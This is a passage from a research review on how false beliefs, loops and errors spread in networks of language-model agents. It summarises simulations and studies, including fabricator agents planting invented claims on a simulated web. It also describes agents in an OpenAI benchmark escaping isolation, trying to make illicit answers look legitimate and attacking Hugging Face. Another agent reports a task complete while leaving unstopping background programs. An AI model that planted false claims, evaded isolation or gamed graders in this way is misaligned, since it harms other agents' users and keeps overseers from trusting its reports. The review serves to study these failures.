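Suppose 30 agents form a ring and each reads the two nearest agents on each side. Agents 1 and 2 wrongly believe that a deadline is 14 March, and any other agent adopts this date once two of the four agents it reads believe it. Agent 3 reads both 1 and 2, so it adopts the date in the first round. Agent 4 reads 2 and 3, so it adopts the date in the second. The error spreads the same way in the other direction, and after 14 rounds the whole ring believes it.

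If each agent still reads four others but none reads both agent 1 and agent 2, no agent ever hears from two believers, so the error does not spread. The error spreads in the ring because neighbours there share other neighbours, a property called clustering.

Clustering instead slows the spread if one believing neighbor is enough to convince an agent. The ring would then gain four believers per round, and every agent would believe the date after seven rounds. In the rearranged network, with agents 1 and 2 still linked, six agents would adopt the date in the first round and up to 18 more in the second. The ring is slower because many of its messages go to agents that already believe the date.

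The example uses a strict threshold, and the advantage of clustering shrinks when adoption depends on chance. Wan and colleagues simulated many combinations of p₁ and p₂ and found that, even in the most favourable conditions, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the range they studied. Clustering helped mainly when p₁ was close to 0 and p₂ was close to 1.

### Thirty agents and one forecast

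Banerjee and Moghaddas tested whether language-model agents fall in that range by letting 30 of them influence one another. At each step, the software calculated the share of an undecided agent's neighbours who believed a weather forecast and gave the model that share as a number out of ten. The agent then adopted the forecast with the probability the model gave. In these runs, agents couldn't drop the belief once they had adopted it.

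In one set of runs, 15% of the agents believed the forecast at the start, and the network had a few well-connected hubs. Forecasts of plausible temperatures spread to all the agents, while implausible ones spread little. For temperatures in between, runs with identical settings split between near-total adoption and little adoption. The forecast can't have died out by chance in the low-adoption runs, since no believer could abandon it. However, each run used a newly drawn network and new initial believers, so part of the split may depend on whether a hub believed the forecast at the start.

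Banerjee and Moghaddas compared networks using a forecast of 36°C, close to the point where outcomes split. They ran 100 simulations on a clustered ring and 100 on a random network with the same average number of links, starting with 12% believers. The final share of believers averaged 67% on the ring and 43% on the random network. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the results overlapped a good deal. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one from each network, the ring has the larger final share of believers about 68% of the time, counting ties as half.

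Complex contagion predicts this pattern, at least for a claim near its tipping point. The sizes are less informative, because every undecided agent got a new chance to adopt at each of 15 steps. Even a 3% chance per step would add up to 37% by the end, and a longer run would probably have produced more believers on both networks.

Reporting every neighbourhood as a number out of ten may also have changed the results. An agent with two believers among its six neighbours would read that three of its ten peers believed the forecast. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that an agent can respond differently to the same proportion when the counts are larger. They told a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post, then asked whether it would share the post. With 2 supporters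 out of 10, it shared the post at most 1% of the time. With 20 out of 100, it did so 20–94% of the time, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini also ran networks of 1,000 agents. Predictions of the size of the spread closely matched the simulations when they included how many contacts each agent had. Predictions that ignored this were wrong, and their errors grew as the number of contacts became more unequal across agents. This problem affects the comparison between the ring and the random network less, because agents in both had about six neighbours.

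The content of a post could also determine whether contagion was simple or complex. When one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the model shared it 82% of the time. It shared the other three posts, about migration and police funding, at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post jumped to 73% of agents once about 1.6% had shared it at the start, while the reach of the others grew gradually with the proportion of initial sharers. The model and instructions were the same each time, so neither a model nor a network can be classed as simple or complex regardless of content. However, these agents had instructions to maximise engagement, and sharing a post isn't the same as believing it.

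### Adding permanent believers and taking them away

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus would survive without the pressure that created it. They raised the share of permanent believers, agents that never dropped the forecast, from zero to 40% and then lowered it to zero again. The other agents could now abandon the forecast as well as adopt it. Each of these agents that believed it received a prompt stating how many of its ten peers still did, and had to reply with one word, MAINTAIN or ABANDON.

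As the share of permanent believers rose, the forecast took hold only once that share was substantial. When the share was then reduced, everyone went on believing the forecast, even after the last permanent believer had gone. With no permanent believers, the group could therefore be in either of two states, depending on its history, which is called hysteresis. It arises here because an agent, whether undecided or a believer, has little reason to change when its peers are in the same state.

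A graph of all believers against permanent believers has one curve for when the number of permanent believers rises and another for when it falls. The area between the curves measures how much they differ. Banerjee and Moghaddas repeated the tests with a second model and with claims about commute times.

| | Qwen, weather | Mistral, weather | Qwen, commute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final share of believers, clustered network | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
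| Final share of believers, random network | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Loop area, plausible claim | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.065 |
| Loop area, borderline claim | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.080 |
| Loop area, implausible claim | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

The downward curve stayed at full adoption, so the area depends almost entirely on the upward curve. An area of 0.252 is roughly what would result if no ordinary agent believed the claim until a quarter of the group were permanent believers, and then every ordinary agent adopted it at once. Mistral's area was zero because the model adopted plausible forecasts so readily that there was no gap between the curves.

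The wide loop for implausible claims therefore shows that these claims were hard to establish, not that agents held them more firmly afterwards. Banerjee and Moghaddas's test is evidence that a consensus can last without further support, but not that it is far harder to remove than to establish, as they conclude. No agent argued against the forecast or saw a better one, so the test can't show how much opposition would have overturned the consensus. The wording also favoured persistence, since the prompt began by stating that the agent currently believed the claim.

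### When a group returns to its original view

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found lock-in without telling agents what they had believed before. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50, showed it everyone else's opinions and asked which of two positions it supported. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone supports the second position) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The probability that an agent chose the first position closely followed

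P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority (elsewhere it is the transmission probability), and h measures the model's own preference. The balance m stops changing on average when m = tanh(β(m + h)), where tanh is another S-shaped curve.

Suppose β is 2 and the model is slightly biased toward the first position, with h at 0.1. The equation has two stable solutions, one at about m = 0.97, where nearly all agents support the first position, and one at about −0.93, where nearly all support the second. A group that starts near the negative solution can stay there for a long time despite the bias. If h is 0.5, only the solution near 1 remains, and the group ends up supporting the first position wherever it starts.

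De Marzo and colleagues fitted this curve to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck in one opinion. To test this, they added stubborn agents to the group of 50 and later withdrew them. With 35 stubborn agents, the group changed its view on how to classify gender and did not change back. On renewable energy, it returned to its original view even after they had added and withdrawn 225 stubborn agents.

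A model's knowledge of a fact might act like the preference h. If so, a group could recover by itself from an error that its models know is false, but stay stuck on a wrong date for a funder's deadline that no agent can recall from training. De Marzo and colleagues' experiment didn't test this because it studied opinions.

Lock-in can also come from the work that agents build on an error, because a late correction conflicts with all the plans and code that assume the error is true. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. When they intervened at step 2, the error had affected 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. This count measures how much work needs redoing, not how strongly agents resist the correction.

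### How many committed agents does it take?

The tipping point depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents that scored points when pairs chose the same word. The agents followed response probabilities taken from four language models. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. In similar simulations, *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the change became more predictable as the population grew from 100 to 10,000.

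A false claim may be harder to spread than a new word, because any word works as long as everyone uses it, and these agents gained by matching their partners. The order of the three placements is probably more useful than the 3% figure.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result, using eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar measured how each model changed its confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer, then used those measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final average confidence. Permanently committing 10% of the agents to the truth moved that average by at most 0.15 and mostly kept the group from agreeing. Simulated groups based on four of the models came to believe well-known falsehoods, which Dhayalkar attributes mainly to small shifts in confidence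 that built up over many exchanges.

In these simulations, each agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour per round. Because no agent saw several peers endorse a claim at once, the simulations couldn't detect the kind of reinforcement that helped the forecast spread round the ring. They still suggest that a group can drift into error without any committed believers.

### Specialists, assigned roles and consensus

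The groups described so far consisted of copies of one model. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, used a simulation called CoevolveSim to compare such groups with mixed ones. The first version, from July 2026, reported 1,280 runs, and a revised version reports 2,560. In each run, 48 agents judged a statement about a medicine, such as whether terbutaline is a treatment for asthma. Over ten rounds, they saw a summary of their neighbours' answers and could change their own.

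Giving copies of a general-purpose model different roles, such as "chemist" or "mathematician", made them change their beliefs more, but they often switched back and forth. Consensus, the share of agents giving the most common answer, rose by only 3–4 percentage points, and the effect of roles on this rise was not statistically significant. Adding models with specialist training in fields such as medicine and chemistry had a much larger effect, with consensus rising by 19 points on random networks and 17 on clustered ones. Matching each specialist's role to its training made no detectable difference to consensus.

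Copies of one model mostly started in full agreement, so their consensus had little room to rise. The mixed groups started with about 70% agreement and still ended with less than the general-purpose groups with roles, so their rise in consensus doesn't mean that specialists made groups more united. Different models brought disagreement into the group, and discussion removed part of it. The measure also doesn't capture whether the shared answer was correct, so a rise could mean that a false belief had spread.

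The small effect of network structure is consistent with the 30-agent experiment, because every agent in CoevolveSim started with its own answer and no claim had to spread from a few believers to everyone else. Savcisens and colleagues predicted consensus slightly better from the mix of answers in the whole population than from the answers of each agent's neighbours.

### One exposure or several

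In the independent-exposure model that Xie and colleagues used, each extra endorsement raises an agent's chance of adopting a claim by less than the one before. With reinforcement, the second or third endorsement can raise it by more than the first. If exposures are independent, a single persistent believer can eventually start a large outbreak, but if reinforcement is strong, a claim may need a minimum number of believers to spread widely. Clustering slows the spread when exposures are independent but can help it when reinforcement is strong.

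The persistence of an error after its source is gone doesn't alone favour either model, because the independent-exposure model also predicts it if agents almost never drop a claim. Implausible forecasts, however, spread only when a large share of agents were permanent believers. This is stronger evidence, and together with the S-shaped curves and the advantage of clustered networks, it favours reinforcement for claims that agents hesitate to accept. *Physics of Agents* (2026) adds some support with a model in which agents change their answers to reduce social pressure from their neighbours. The model predicted group behaviour on new questions and new kinds of network better than standard baselines did.

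Other results fit independent exposures better. In the experiment with six copies of Grok, a single wrong agent convinced a third of its readers, however many readers it had. Xie and colleagues passed a codeword along a chain, and it reached 92% of agents although each agent read only one other. But a chain is a poor test, because each agent has only one neighbour, so a single endorsement is also unanimous. An agent that follows its only neighbour might ignore the same message if five other neighbours didn't repeat it.

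One weakness in the evidence for reinforcement is that Banerjee and Moghaddas, Baumann and Starnini, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert all told agents how many peers, or what share of them, held a view. Agents in a working team usually read messages instead and have to notice that several agree. The S-shaped curve may therefore come partly from telling a small model how many peers agree and asking for a one-word answer about something it can't check.

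A decisive experiment would use capable language models, ordinary messages and claims with known answers. Each agent would read messages from six peers, with zero to six of them endorsing a false claim and the rest discussing something else. The endorsements would sometimes cite separate sources and sometimes the same one. The researchers would fit an independent-exposure model and a reinforcement model to the individual responses, then use each to predict how far the claim would spread on clustered and random networks from one, two or four neighbouring believers. They would repeat each run with the same network and initial believers. If a second endorsement had no more effect than the independent-exposure model predicts, and clustering did not help the claim spread, the case for reinforcement in working teams would be weak.

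## Spread through shared websites, boards and files

Write-back can make one source look like several. Each agent that accepts a claim publishes another article supporting it, and an agent that searches later often can't tell that the articles share an origin.

Yu and colleagues planted false claims on a simulated web. In one run on Claude Sonnet 5, an agent called the fabricator was instructed to promote the claim that Amazon has an internal division called Project Bindweed for research on drone deliveries. In the first round, a second agent found a single article about the division, written by the fabricator. It said it was uncertain because only one source mentioned the division by name. A round later, its search returned two such articles. The agent wrote that two "independent sources" confirmed the division, accepted the claim and published its own article. Both articles it found must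 have originated with the fabricator's claim, because none of the original web pages mentioned the name.

New articles can also push older pages out of the search results. In a run on GPT-5.5, the claim was about a Xiaomi wristband that doesn't exist. One agent's first search returned the fabricator's article and two real pages about other wristbands, and the agent noted that it lacked independent evidence. In the next round, all three results were articles by agents in the experiment, and the agent accepted the claim.

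### Ten models and 540 invented claims

Each of the 540 claims is that a made-up thing belongs to a larger set, for example that an invented person has joined a real pop group. The fabricator first acts alone, sending a message to its neighbours and publishing an article. All six agents then take part in ten rounds. Yu and colleagues call the five agents other than the fabricator honest, although they can be mistaken.

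Yu and colleagues ran this on ten models and three networks. In the first network, every agent could message every other. In the second, a binary tree, the fabricator was at the top and messages passed only between adjacent levels. The third had two communities, with the fabricator in one. The table gives the percentage of honest agents that accepted the claim at the end, alongside the percentage of claims each model accepted when asked without discussion or search.

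| Model | Asked alone | Fully connected | Binary tree | Two communities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
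| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

Models accepted 0–9.1% of the claims when alone and 33.7–96.0% after interacting. The low starting figures mostly show that models don't believe in things they have never heard of. The differences between models are more informative. Larger Qwen models weren't more resistant, and even the most resistant model accepted about a third of the claims after interacting.

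In these runs the fabricator used the same model as the honest agents. When Yu and colleagues instead used Qwen3-8B as the fabricator on a sample of 100 claims, acceptance was only 10.0% for Claude Opus 5, 17.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 30.6% for GPT-5.5. A copy of the same model apparently persuaded these stronger models much more easily, perhaps because it wrote better articles. Many real teams consist of copies of one model, so the higher figures may be more relevant.

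Agents accepted implausible claims somewhat less often. Averaged over the four Qwen models, acceptance was 97.8% for highly plausible claims, 96.0% for moderately plausible ones, 83.9% for implausible ones and 82.4% for impossible ones. Accepting a plausible claim isn't obviously unreasonable here, since the simulated web contained no evidence against it and most product news is true. Accepting claims that contradict mathematics or physics is harder to excuse. Some agents did check claims against what they knew. A Gemini agent, told that a paper had identified the largest prime number, rejected this because Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes.

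The agents also relied on the claims later, when making recommendations. For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues asked each honest agent to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as smart wristbands. Depending on the model and on whether it could search again, 13.1–75.8% of the answers included the nonexistent item, usually in first place. The team modelled this test on a 2026 case in China, in which paid promoters published many web articles about a nonexistent wristband and several AI assistants then recommended it.

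### Why the message network mattered so little

For most models, acceptance differed by only a few percentage points between the three networks. To find out how the claims spread, Yu and colleagues switched search, messages and memory on and off in different combinations, using Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network. With search alone, 85.0% of honest agents accepted the claim, compared with 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with memory alone. The last figure was close to the 4.1% who accepted it with none of the three. Acceptance was 29.8% with messages and memory together, and between 84.4% and 88.2% with every combination that included search.

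This may explain why the network made little difference. In the binary tree, a message from the fabricator takes two rounds to reach the bottom, and the agent in between has to pass the claim on. An article by the fabricator is available to everyone in the next round. A searchable web in effect links every agent to every other, so a growth condition calculated from the message network alone would leave out those links.

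The explanation is partly an inference, because the team didn't compare the three networks with search switched off. Claude Opus 5 is also an exception, since its acceptance was 13.5 points higher in the fully connected network than in the two communities. Messages may therefore matter more for models that don't simply accept an article's claims.

Claims did spread at different speeds in the different networks. With the Qwen models, among claims that some agents came to accept after the first round, the last switch to acceptance came on average at round 3.73 in the network with two communities and at round 5.07 in the fully connected network. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours were slower because they received more conflicting messages.

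### How much write-back added

Publishing by honest agents had little effect on how many of them accepted the claim. When they never published anything, 83.1% accepted it, compared with 84.4% when they published after accepting it. When they could also publish doubts and rejections, acceptance fell only to 80.4%.

One reason is that a single fabricated article was usually enough to convince the model. In a separate test without discussion, Yu and colleagues gave the model ten search results and varied how many came from a fabricator. Acceptance was 88.1% with one fabricated article and at least 98.0% with five or more. Further articles can't add much if the model already believes the first one. The fabricator also published a new article every round, so there were many repeats even without help from honest agents.

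These tests all used Qwen3-8B. The Sonnet 5 agent behaved differently and requested a second source for Project Bindweed. Write-back could matter much more for a model that requests corroboration and then miscounts its sources, but nobody seems to have tested this yet.

Write-back might also matter more once the original source stops publishing. Acceptance barely changed after the fabricator stopped, even for impossible claims, and keeping it active to the end would have added at most 2.6 points. But its old articles remained, and the honest agents kept their memories and went on publishing. The team didn't remove these influences one at a time, so the result doesn't show which of them sustained the belief. Later corrections reduced acceptance but didn't eliminate it.

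### Testimony that outlasts the liar

Agents in that experiment could search for outside information, but there was none to find about the made-up entities. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups enough evidence to work out the truth and then had one member lie. In each of 120 puzzles, five agents had to say where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, but their accounts together determined the answer. Two agents had seen the last move. In one puzzle, Hannah and Lucas both see a turnip reach the green pantry, and Hannah then claims someone moved it back to the green bottle.

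Yan and colleagues ran every puzzle with and without the lie on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. At least three of the other four agents chose the right place in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest and in 14.2% when one agent lied. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents reached no agreement.

About 85% of the final gap was already there after the agents had read one another's testimony but before they discussed it. Discussion then helped the honest groups, while in the others it mainly turned uncertain votes into votes for the false location. The remaining three agents mentioned the honest witness's account about as often as the liar's, but 70.7% of their statements came to endorse the liar's location and only 25.4% the honest witness's.

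Yan and colleagues repeated the puzzles on GPT-5.5 to test whether false testimony still misleads the group when the liar isn't there to defend it. They removed the key witness after its turn to testify, before any discussion. When the witness had given no evidence, the other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 puzzles, so they usually didn't need its account. When it had given false testimony, they reached a correct majority in only 37, not much different from when the liar stayed to argue. In the last round, 273 agents across these runs still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed it.

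When the liar stayed in the discussion, more agents went on to cite its story, but its presence had little effect on the outcome. As with the articles on the simulated web, silencing the source left its statement visible to every agent that had read it.

The lies were hard to refute, which may explain part of the failure. If Hannah says that the turnip moved again after Lucas last saw it, Lucas's honest account doesn't necessarily contradict hers. Invented extra moves were the most damaging kind of lie. Groups recovered best when the liar instead misrepresented when it had received an old report. Limited reasoning may also have contributed, as two of the models ran at low reasoning effort and the third had reasoning switched off.

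Adding three newcomers with no evidence of their own made the groups more cautious but no more accurate. Majorities for the false location became 90% less common, but correct majorities became less common too. Yan and colleagues found that the newcomers often cited both original testimonies and rarely endorsed either.

### A false belief about a grader

In July 2026, agents built on a false belief that no experimenter had planted. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some found that they could leave messages in an internal store for software packages. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's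 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't give access to the code. Within hours of the board's creation, they had found another way to get the code. According to METR, they could have submitted it for full marks. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. Many therefore spent days looking for ways to make their answers appear legitimate.

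METR believes these efforts made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11 July. The agents' belief also seems to have contributed to the attack. An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour were interested in the scoring program, though the investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

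The record doesn't fully show whether agents formed the belief independently or got it from one another. Their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and METR traces the idea of a grader reading their records to the published ExploitGym paper. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal model, so many could have drawn the same conclusion from the same documents, which would make it a common-cause error. The inference was fairly reasonable, because the instructions did prohibit other approaches and the agents couldn't see how OpenAI had configured the scoring.

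Agents also told one another about the scorer. About ten hours after the board began, its founder handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The founder said the code was known but the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it checked how an agent had obtained the code. The newcomer later directed hundreds of other agents. Agents came to call any agent that had seen the code "poisoned", and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at it.

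The board clearly contributed here, because agents began to draw practical conclusions from the belief. Others argued that poisoned agents could no longer pass and so had nothing to lose, to persuade them to risk their own runs in experiments for the group. METR doesn't report how many agents got the belief from the board and how many from the paper, so a transmission rate can't be calculated.

The belief was also hard to test because grading took place only after an agent had stopped working, so an agent that submitted the code couldn't report back that it had passed. A few attempts to learn about the scorer from finished runs did send information back, but METR describes none that revealed the missing check. Agents who held the belief also had a reason not to try the most direct test, submitting the code, since the belief implied that they would fail.

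Agents on the same board were better at correcting errors they could observe. When the virtual machines some agents were using restarted unexpectedly, an early theory was that the machines were short of memory. The theory lost support after other agents reported restarts with hardly any memory in use. Another agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts from very little data, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. But agents didn't always correct errors in time. Some rushed their plans because of a later forecast of restarts that didn't happen.

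METR's investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found mistakes in its analysis, which also often reflected the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. The classifications of the agents' motives depend on this analysis, though the finding that OpenAI ran no such check does not.

### Who is speaking on Moltbook?

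Agents on OpenAI's internal board couldn't be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. METR found at least one agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

On a public website, it can be unclear whether an agent wrote a message. Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026, was meant only for AI agents. Within days, accounts claimed to be conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. These posts may not show how beliefs spread among agents, because humans may have written some of them. Security researchers found that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists reported that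 humans could post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Four gaps of four hours give a value of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

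By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted public attention, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. Another theme, agents writing about "my human", echoed a prompt that Moltbook supplied.

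These figures are uncertain because Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a human to log it in again. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that humans controlled them. But Li contradicts this elsewhere, explaining a rise in regular accounts over the following days by saying that they needed no manual login and returned before the human operators.

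*Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post off schedule because someone mentioned it, a failed request ran again or its owner's laptop shut down. Irregular posting is therefore only weak evidence of a human author, although very regular posting is good evidence of automation.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that a private instruction could have produced any post an agent might write by itself. A reader who can't see the instructions therefore can't tell whether the agent was told to write the post. A partial exception is a reply that appears so soon after an event that no person could have written and sent an instruction in time. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, because even an agent that posts unprompted follows files in which a human has set out its beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

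If a false claim appears on Moltbook, researchers may not know whether an agent made it up or a person planted it. They also can't count the agents that have adopted it, because one person may control several accounts and some content may come from humans imitating agents, as *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges. In Li's data, four accounts produced about a third of the comments collected, and when they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

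METR had the agents' transcripts, so it could trace almost any message on OpenAI's board to the agent that wrote it. Researchers who study Moltbook mostly have only the public posts, so they may not be able to tell whether a hundred accounts repeating the same false claim are agents that persuaded one another or one person with a script.

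## Loops and identical mistakes across many agents

A false claim can appear a hundred times without spreading between agents. One agent may be stuck repeating it, or many copies of a model may each have made the same mistake without communicating.

### How one agent gets stuck

An agent chooses its next action based on the text in its context, much of which records its own recent actions. Language models learn to continue patterns, so three identical searches in a row can make a fourth more likely, much as past errors make further errors more likely. The fourth search then adds another example of the pattern. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops as self-reinforcing and hard for a model to escape, although many newer models handle the simplest kind better.

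An agent can also repeat itself because nothing around it has changed. In *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent had one tool for finding unvisited servers on a grid and another for marking them as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking anything, so it got the same server each time, and this near-identical information led it to the same choice. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that loops were less common when the model's perceptions were noisy, perhaps because each step then looked a little different.

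Forgetting is another cause of loops. Chen and colleagues counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier tool call with the same inputs and got the same result. They ran Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls. The agent looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history available, and in 57.3% when it had to summarise its history each time the history passed 4,096 tokens.

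To test whether missing records caused the repeated calls, the researchers took 300 moments at which the agent was about to act and prepared its history with and without the last completed call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time when it could see the record and 48.8% when it couldn't. A record of an action therefore mostly discourages an immediate repeat, whereas imitation alone would make one more likely. Perhaps one record reminds the agent that it has already made the call, while several identical records form a pattern that it continues, but the experiment didn't vary the number of repeats.

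Keeping the record doesn't always prevent repeated calls, though. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

Agents that loop use more actions and tokens, and they fail more often. Qwen3-8B's looping runs used 10.5 more actions and about 11,000 more tokens than its other runs. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the rest. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, which would explain part of this gap. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop, the share of looping runs fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops may therefore be mostly a symptom of failure in the smaller model but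 a cause of it in the larger one.

### Speech and action in Project Sid

Agents' false beliefs that an action was finished were already a known problem in 2024. Besides the villager with the imaginary bagel, *Project Sid* describes two agents, Abby and Bob. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. One language-model call writes Abby's reply, "Sure thing!", while a separate call chooses her next action, which is to go exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe that doesn't exist.

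Altera.AL's remedy was an architecture of about ten modules that run at the same time. One of them, the Cognitive Controller, receives selected information, makes the main decision and sends it to the others, so the speech module works from the same decision as the rest of the agent. An action-awareness module compares an action's expected result with its actual result. An agent acting as if it had made a pickaxe can then detect that it has none.

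The company tested 25 agents that started too far apart to meet. With all the modules, the agents collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, and they collected fewer without action awareness. This evidence is indirect because the test counted items, not false beliefs or loops. The test also couldn't show whether the Cognitive Controller kept speech and action consistent, because the stripped-down version used for comparison also included it.

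### Replies that call for replies

Two agents can keep replying to each other even if neither would loop alone, and they don't have to repeat themselves to do it. The harness often runs an agent whenever a message arrives, and a message that ends with a question invites an answer. If every message gets a reply with probability q, an exchange lasts 1/(1 − q) messages on average. That is 10 messages when q is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and the exchange never ends when q is 1.

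Shapira and colleagues tried to create such a loop in February 2026. Their agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model memory, messaging accounts and scheduled tasks. A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, which in effect set q close to 1. The agents talked for about an hour, designed a protocol for coordinating, and then shut down the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going.

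An earlier version of *Agents of Chaos* said that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later version's figure of one hour is probably more accurate, because that version links to logs of the episode. It gives no new token count, so it is unclear how many tokens the exchange used.

Some other loops had less to do with conversation. A researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file that would change each time it was checked. Ash wrote two background programs, neither with a stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. Another agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered until the team restricted it to unread ones. Flux once mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

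The team had started these tests after an apparently endless exchange between agents alarmed the agents' owner, who shut one of them down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) argues that a loop becomes endless when no effective limit covers the path that feeds outputs back in as inputs. Popular frameworks let developers cap how many turns an agent takes. But a cap on each run may not stop two agents that restart each other with new messages, and it wouldn't stop a background program like Ash's.

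### Customers that talk like sellers

Long conversations can also make agents more alike. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents with separate instructions and private goals negotiate with each other, for example over a hotel room. The customer's agent sometimes began to talk like the hotel's agent. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of this "echoing" ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and setting.

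Reasoning models echoed only slightly less often than other models, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Echoing typically appeared after seven or more turns. It was easy to miss because about 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found the echoing among those. Having agents reply in a structured format at certain points cut the rate to 9%.

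Customer agents echoed their partners more often than seller agents did. The team suggests this is because models have seen more examples of company roles in training. If so, a customer agent that starts to sound like a hotel may be falling back on the model's usual role as a helpful service agent rather than copying its partner, and it might do the same with a partner that sounded nothing like a hotel. The comparison is uneven, though, because the team tested 22 customer configurations but only three seller configurations.

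### Eighteen agents, one branch name

Agents built on one model can make identical choices even when they start work at the same moment. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, 30 such agents came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a code branch (a separate line of changes) named "mvp-game-loop".

In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in one run presumably couldn't see the stories from another, so the shared title is good evidence of a common cause. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

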